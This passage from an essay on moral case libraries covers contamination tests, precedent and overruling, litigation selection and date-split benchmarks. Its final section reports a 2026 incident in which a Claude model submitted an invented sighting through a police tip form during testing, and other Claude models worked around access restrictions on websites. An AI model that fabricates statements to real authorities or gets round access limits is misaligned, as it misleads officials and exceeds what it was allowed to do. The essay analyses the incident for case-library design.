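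Williamson considers this a poor argument for complicated theories in philosophy. He grants that a program trained on enough human verdicts might answer new thought experiments as people do. But it would still offer no intelligible theory, and its answers would not show which human verdicts were true. Delphi supports his point, since it succeeded on unseen examples by predicting crowdworkers' opinions.

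Organisers can check for recitation by altering a famous case. Some changes should not affect any framework's verdict, while others should reverse one framework's verdict but not the other's.

| Version of the bridge case | Act utilitarian | Rule against killing as a means |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Push | Do not push |
| A runaway mine cart replaces the trolley | Push | Do not push |
| The five on the track are shop dummies | Do not push | Do not push |
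| The heavy man is a shop dummy | Push | Push |

A model that has only learned "utilitarians push and Kantians refuse" will get the first two rows right and make one mistake in each of the others. The gap between its scores on original and altered cases gives a rough measure of how much it relies on memory, but measuring the gap reliably takes a fair number of cases. If a model gave the correct verdict for its theory on 95% of 40 famous cases and 80% of 40 altered ones, the 15-point difference would barely be large enough to rule out luck.

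Changes of wording alone can make a model contradict itself. In *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), about 18% of all pairs of answers were contradictory, though perhaps partly because the prompts stressed different duties. An unreliable model may contradict itself even about cases it has never seen, so such contradictions are not evidence of contamination. To distinguish contamination from unreliability, the organisers would have to reword famous and new cases in the same ways and compare the results.

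The most direct protection is a private test set, a collection of new cases that the organisers never publish. This is worth the trouble because published verdicts can be copied into other datasets. MMLU, for instance, reuses examples from ETHICS, so a developer who excluded only one of the two from a model's training data could still train the model on the shared verdicts.

If the cases are secret, outsiders cannot check the verdicts. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin could find the doubtful answers in ETHICS only because anyone can read it. Scores on a private set also become less reliable as the set is reused, even if no case leaks. Suppose supporters submit 20 versions of a framework, each of which would match 85% of verdicts in the long run, and the organisers report every score on the same 100 private cases. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best of them will score about 91% by luck,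 and the supporters will naturally choose it.

Organisers could limit each framework to one or two submissions and hold back a final batch of cases that no framework has been tested on. After each trial, they could publish the cases they used so that critics could examine the verdicts. They could then write new cases for the next trial.

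## Verdicts that later generations rejected

If the organisers write new cases for every trial, nobody can memorise the answers in advance. But the people judging those cases will still belong to one generation, and they will make some mistakes that nearly all their contemporaries make.

Suppose a library holds 1,000 cases from a single period. On 40 of them, almost everyone alive at the time is wrong. On the other 960, each judge independently errs 5% of the time. With one judge per case, the library contains about 48 random errors and 40 shared ones. If five judges vote on each case, the random errors fall to about one, but the 40 shared errors remain. Another 9,000 cases from the same period would add about 360 more shared errors. Finding these errors requires verdicts from outside the period or an argument that people at the time ignored.

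### Segregation in the law reports

In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the US Supreme Court upheld a Louisiana law that required separate railway carriages for white and Black passengers. The case became the main authority for "separate but equal" facilities. In 1927 the Court relied on it when it let Mississippi keep a Chinese American girl out of a school for white children. The Court rejected the doctrine for state schools in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954).

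A moral framework that condemned segregation would have been scored as wrong on every earlier ruling that upheld it. Its supporters could have raised its score by adding one clause that allowed the state to separate people by race, much as Kant's clause about wives fitted the opinions of his time.

The judges in these cases decided what the Constitution allowed, and a judge can think a law is both constitutional and immoral. A curator who records "constitutional" as "permitted" in a moral library loses that distinction. But many people at the time thought segregation was morally acceptable, so a survey of moral opinion then would have contained much of the same error.

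### How courts overrule

Whereas distinguishing leaves a precedent in force, overruling takes away its authority, even over cases with identical facts.

The Supreme Court had ruled against segregated universities twice in 1950 without overruling *Plessy*. In *Sweatt v. Painter*, it found that a new law school for Black students in Texas was not equal to the established one, partly because it lacked the same reputation. In *McLaurin v. Oklahoma State Regents*, a university had admitted a Black student but made him sit apart. FindLaw's *Landmark Decisions (Part 3)* notes that the Court looked beyond buildings and other tangible assets in both cases, as it did in *Brown*. In *Brown*, however, the justices assumed that the schools were equal in their tangible assets, so they had to decide whether separation itself was unequal.

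They held that it was. The opinion, as printed in The American Yawp's *Brown v. Board of Education of Topeka* (1954), quotes a finding that legally enforced segregation gives Black children a sense of inferiority and holds back their education. The justices said that "modern authority" supported this finding, whatever psychologists had known in 1896, and rejected any language in *Plessy* that contradicted it. They also examined the history of the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees equal protection of the laws, but found it inconclusive about schools, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Transcript of Brown v. Board of Education* (1954).

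*LegalBench* (2023), a set of legal tests for language models, lists two grounds for overruling besides new knowledge. The earlier court may have stated or applied the law wrongly, or the later court may want to change it. For a case library, the recorded ground matters as much as the new verdict. A utilitarian can use the finding about children's education directly, but a Kantian would object to the insult of separating people by race even if every child did equally well afterwards. A library that recorded only the educational harm would omit that objection.

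Courts also differ in their power to overrule. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) models the same English and Welsh courts as Di Florio and colleagues. In its model, a higher court can overrule a lower one at any time, but a court can overrule itself only if its own decisions do not bind it. The UK Supreme Court can therefore overrule itself, while the Court of Appeal is normally bound by its own past decisions.

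Even a court that is free to overrule its precedents needs a reason to do so. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the US Supreme Court overruled its 1973 decision that the Constitution protects a right to abortion. As Caputo recounts, the majority described following precedent as a norm "but not an inexorable command", while the dissenters accused the majority of abandoning a principle central to the rule of law.

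### Delete, relabel or date

A library's curators must decide what to do with a case whose verdict a later court has overruled. Suppose a hypothetical library contains 100 American rulings from before 1954, eight of which uphold segregation. An "equality" framework rejects segregation in all eight and matches 88 of the other 92 verdicts. A "custom" framework, which defers to established practice, accepts segregation in all eight and matches 84 of the others.

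| Treatment of the eight rulings | Equality framework | Custom framework |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them as they are | 88 of 100 (88%) | 92 of 100 (92%) |
| Delete them | 88 of 92 (96%) | 84 of 92 (91%) |
| Reverse the verdicts | 96 of 100 (96%) | 84 of 100 (84%) |
| Keep both verdicts and pool them | 96 of 108 (89%) | 92 of 108 (85%) |

Deleting the cases puts the equality framework ahead, but it also removes the clearest evidence of how the two frameworks differ. Reversing the verdicts keeps that evidence and raises the lead from four cases to 12. However, it hides that the library was once wrong, so users have no warning that other verdicts may be wrong too. Pooling both verdicts does not help separate the frameworks, because every framework matches exactly one verdict in each pair.

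The best policy is to keep both verdicts with their dates and never pool them. The organisers can then report scores of 88 against 92 on the law as it stood in 1950, and 96 against 84 on the law today. A case-based machine should retrieve only the verdict now in force.

It can be hard to date an overruling. *Brown* applied only to public education, and the Court did not extend the principle to city buses until 1956. The editor who summarised the case in the law report *Brown v Board of Education* framed the question as whether *Plessy* was "inapplicable to public education" but gave the outcome as overturning *Plessy*. A curator following the narrow reading would change the school cases as of 1954 and leave the railway cases alone. The curator must also trace the rulings that relied on *Plessy*, such as the 1927 ruling. Under Horty's reason model, each of those rulings contributes its own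 ranking of reasons, so removing *Plessy* alone would leave much of the constraint on later decisions in place.

Curators might use a language model to do this tracing. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) tested several models on US Supreme Court decisions and found that the models did worse on older cases, even though the overrulings were explicit. The models could identify that an earlier case cannot overrule a later one, but they made errors with dates in longer, open-ended tasks. Newer models may do better, but curators should still check the oldest cases by hand.

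### Which disputes reach a judge

A library built from court rulings has another bias, because most disputes never produce a ruling. Priest and Klein argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) that the disputes that do are disproportionately close cases.

Suppose a care-home resident breaks a hip and sues the home for carelessness. In Priest and Klein's model, the home's conduct is a point on a line, with more careless conduct further to the right. The legal standard is another point, and the resident wins if the conduct lies on it or to its right. Both sides know the standard, but each estimates the conduct with some random error. From that estimate, each side works out the chance that the resident will win. They go to trial if

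P(resident) − P(home) > (C − S) ÷ J

where the two P's are each side's estimate of that chance, C is the total cost of a trial, S is the total cost of settling and J is the damages.

Say the damages are £90,000, a trial costs £30,000 and settling costs £12,000, with each side paying half the costs. The threshold is then (30 − 12) ÷ 90, or 20 percentage points.

- **A close case.** The resident's estimate falls exactly on the legal standard, so she thinks she has a 50% chance. The home's estimate is one standard error more favourable to itself, which makes the chance 16%. The gap is 34 points. She will accept no less than £36,000 and the home will pay no more than £23,400, so they go to trial.
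- **A clear case.** Her estimate is two standard errors below the standard and the home's is three. They put her chances at about 2% and 0.1%. The gap is only 2 points, so they settle.

The two sides disagree equally about the conduct in both cases, but the disagreement affects the predicted result much more when the conduct is near the standard. As both sides' estimates become more accurate, only the cases closest to the standard go to trial, and the plaintiffs' success rate approaches 50% wherever the standard lies. Lee and Klerman (2016) proved that this follows from the model's assumptions, which include equal stakes for both sides.

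Later research supports part of the theory. In a 2025 review, *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, Klerman and Lee conclude that cases which go to trial are rarely a random sample of disputes, but find the evidence for the 50% prediction weak. Joel Waldfogel's *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory* (1995) is among the best evidence for that prediction. Plaintiffs' success rates were close to 50% where about one case in ten went to trial, but varied widely where trials were common. Chang and Hubbard also found strongly suggestive support in about half a million Taiwanese observations. However, Priest and Klein had inferred from a 1% trial rate that nearly all American cases settle, when the settlement rate is nearer two-thirds because judges dispose of many cases without a trial. Real courts are therefore far from the limit at which the 50% prediction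 is exact.

Cases that go to trial need not be the closest ones either. In a study of medical malpractice, experts reviewed the files of settled and tried claims. Only 10% of the claims that involved a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of those that did not. If the two kinds of claim were equally common, errors would feature in half the disputes but only 30% of the trials. One explanation is that doctors who know they made a mistake prefer to settle. A study of private prosecutions in thirteenth-century England also found a large difference between tried and settled cases, but its direction is unclear from Klerman and Lee's review. They report guilty verdicts in 82% of the tried cases and 37% of the settled ones, yet also describe the prosecutors' success rate at trial as low. A study of New York injury claims found almost no selection.

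Curators should therefore expect a library of rulings to be unrepresentative, but they shouldn't assume they know in what way. Collections of moral cases are probably unrepresentative too, because people seldom write to advice columns about questions they find easy.

In Priest and Klein's model, two sides have little reason to go to trial when both are sure how a court will rule. In 1910 a lawyer would have told most Black passengers that a challenge to segregated carriages was hopeless. The practices that a period takes most for granted may therefore produce few rulings, and a curator who counted those rulings would underestimate how common the practices were.

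### Fitting on old cases, scoring on new ones

Splitting the cases by date tests whether a framework would have anticipated a change in verdicts. The organisers choose a cut-off, say 1950, and let supporters fit their frameworks to earlier verdicts. They then freeze the frameworks and score them on later verdicts.

The overall score is a poor measure of anticipation, because most verdicts do not change. Suppose later verdicts agree with the older practice in 180 of 200 cases and reverse it in the other 20. A framework that always repeats the older practice scores 90%. Another framework anticipates 12 of the 20 reversals but wrongly predicts a change in 15 of the unchanged cases. It scores only 88.5%, even though the first framework anticipated no reversals. The organisers should report scores for the reversed and unchanged cases separately. They need both because a framework that rejected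 every established practice would score 100% on the reversals.

A good score on the reversals counts in a framework's favour only if the changes were improvements, and the test cannot show that they were. In 1880 the Supreme Court struck down a West Virginia law that kept Black men off juries. A framework fitted to that ruling and scored on *Plessy* 16 years later would lose a mark for predicting equal treatment. Similarly, a framework fitted to rulings from the decades before *Dobbs* would probably have predicted that the right to abortion would survive, and people who disagree about abortion will disagree about whether that was a failure.

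Each change in moral verdicts needs its own argument, not just a general impression of moral progress. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) asked 240 participants how much other people value being kind, honest, nice and good today, and how much people did about 100 years ago. On average, they rated people of the past higher. Half of the participants then talked to a language model trained only on old text and tried to predict its moral opinions, while the other half did the same with a modern model. The average rating of people 100 years ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66 out of 7 in the first group, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 in the second. The median session lasted 22 minutes, and a belief that can change this much in that time is a weak basis for deciding which century's verdicts to trust.

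### ProgressGym and its successors

The most ambitious attempt to turn moral change into a benchmark dates from 2024. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, worried that AI systems trained on present-day opinions would entrench present-day mistakes. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from the 13th to the 21st century and trained two language models for each of the nine centuries, 18 in all, to stand in for the people of the time. They measured each model's values on 19 scales, using 5,104 questions, and set three challenges for methods that train an AI system on people's preferences:

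- **Follow:** keep up with each century's values as they change.
- **Predict:** get close to the values of later centuries, having seen only earlier ones.
- **Coevolve:** do the same when the AI system's answers also influence the simulated people.

Qiu and colleagues tried two approaches. "Lifelong" methods retrain the system on each new century's preferences. "Extrapolative" methods project past changes forward and train the system on the projected preferences. They combined each approach with two standard training techniques. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first builds a separate model to score answers, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from the preferences directly. The table gives the best result for each combination, where higher is better. The extrapolative results use their more sophisticated form of extrapolation.

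| Approach | Technique | Follow | Predict | Coevolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong | RLHF | 4.3 | 23.3 | 38.6 |
| Extrapolative | RLHF | 6.8 | 29.5 | Failed |
| Lifelong | DPO | 7.0 | 31.7 | 36.7 |
| Extrapolative | DPO | 6.7 | 30.1 | 39.0 |

Extrapolating the trend helped a great deal with RLHF, but with DPO it predicted later values slightly worse than keeping up with current values did. In one combination, extrapolation damaged the system so badly that it could no longer follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and far from conclusive.

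Their "measure of progress" is closeness to the values of later centuries, with more distant centuries weighted more heavily. They call this value-neutral because it does not specify a direction in advance. But it assumes that later values are better, an assumption every test split by date needs. If later generations became cruel again, a system that anticipated the change would count as having made progress.

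The stand-ins for past people are also doubtful. Qiu and colleagues made them by further training Llama 3, which had already been trained on a vast amount of modern text. They acknowledge that their results suggest the models have a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values, and that the texts, nearly all in English, have little cultural diversity.

Newer projects avoid the first of these problems by training models from scratch on old text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces Polish models trained on text from before 1918 and also describes Ranke-4B, a set of models with cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946. Yakura and colleagues used talkie in their experiment, a model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). The separation from later text is imperfect because the training data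 included misdated documents, so talkie can reproduce some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Its makers also used modern Claude models to improve its conversation.

Such models would make a date-split test much fairer, since an executor trained on no text about *Brown* cannot reproduce its verdict from memory. The organisers would still have to ask for verdicts, rather than only measure how improbable the model rates the later ones. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that talkie's basic version predicts text from after its cut-off about 41% worse than earlier text. Much of that difference could be due to unfamiliar names, machines and phrases that have no moral content.

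A historical model also cannot show what most people of its time believed. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, warns that the written record is a biased sample of past behaviour. Yakura and colleagues make a similar point and recommend checking a model's answers against surveys from the period. They based one of their 12 test items on a 1936 poll question about whether a married woman should take a paid job if her husband could support her. Polls of that kind hardly existed before the 1930s, so curators cannot check a model of 1850 in this way.

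### Cases with no past counterpart

A date-split test assumes that old and new cases are about similar things, but some new cases have no close counterpart in any earlier library. A library from 2015 could not have included a case about an AI agent operating freely on the web, because no such agents existed. This differs from LaCroix and Luccioni's long-tail argument, which concerns situations too rare for a dataset to include.

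On 9 October 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes one of them. In an automated test, the company had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out filling in forms. One page described an unsolved homicide and had a police tip form. The model left the name blank and wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it, but the department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting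 the tip "unacceptable".

Older cases settle part of this. Suppose the library contains a bored teenager who sends the police an invented sighting, and an office trainee who is told to practise filling in forms and carelessly submits a real one. The first case supports the verdict that nobody should send a false tip. The second shows that an instruction to practise is a poor excuse, and that the supervisor who gave it shares the blame. The police's complaint also has plenty of precedents, since people expect a company that discovers a fault in its product to warn those affected promptly. A utilitarian, a Kantian and a virtue ethicist would probably accept all three verdicts, so the case does little to help us choose between their frameworks.

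The analogy depends on how the curators recorded the reason for condemning the teenager, who knew that the sighting was invented. If they wrote "the tip was false", the reason also applies to Claude's tip. If they wrote "the sender knew the tip was false", someone must decide whether a language model that writes "I recall seeing someone" knows that it saw nobody. The curators could have chosen either wording without noticing the difference, because every sender they had in mind was a person.

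For other incidents, the choice of analogy is disputed. Bot Mutiny reports that Claude models worked around restrictions to reach data available only for a fee, which sounds like slipping into a cinema without a ticket. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) refers to restrictions on "certain public data", which sounds more like ignoring a queue at a public library. Both descriptions may be accurate, since agencies sometimes charge for public records, but a case-based machine would probably reach a harsher verdict if given the first.

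Better instructions would have prevented the false tip, but it is hard to write instructions for situations that nobody has seen. Hart, whom Caputo quotes, thought that anyone who tries to regulate the future has two handicaps, ignorance of the facts to come and uncertainty about their own aims. Anthropic had both when it wrote its instructions. It did not foresee that a random page might contain a police form, and the word "destructive" does not make clear whether a false lead in a murder inquiry counts. Curators who add the case to a library will have to be the first to settle that question. They should date their verdict and record their reasons, because people with ten more years' experience of AI agents may want to overrule it.
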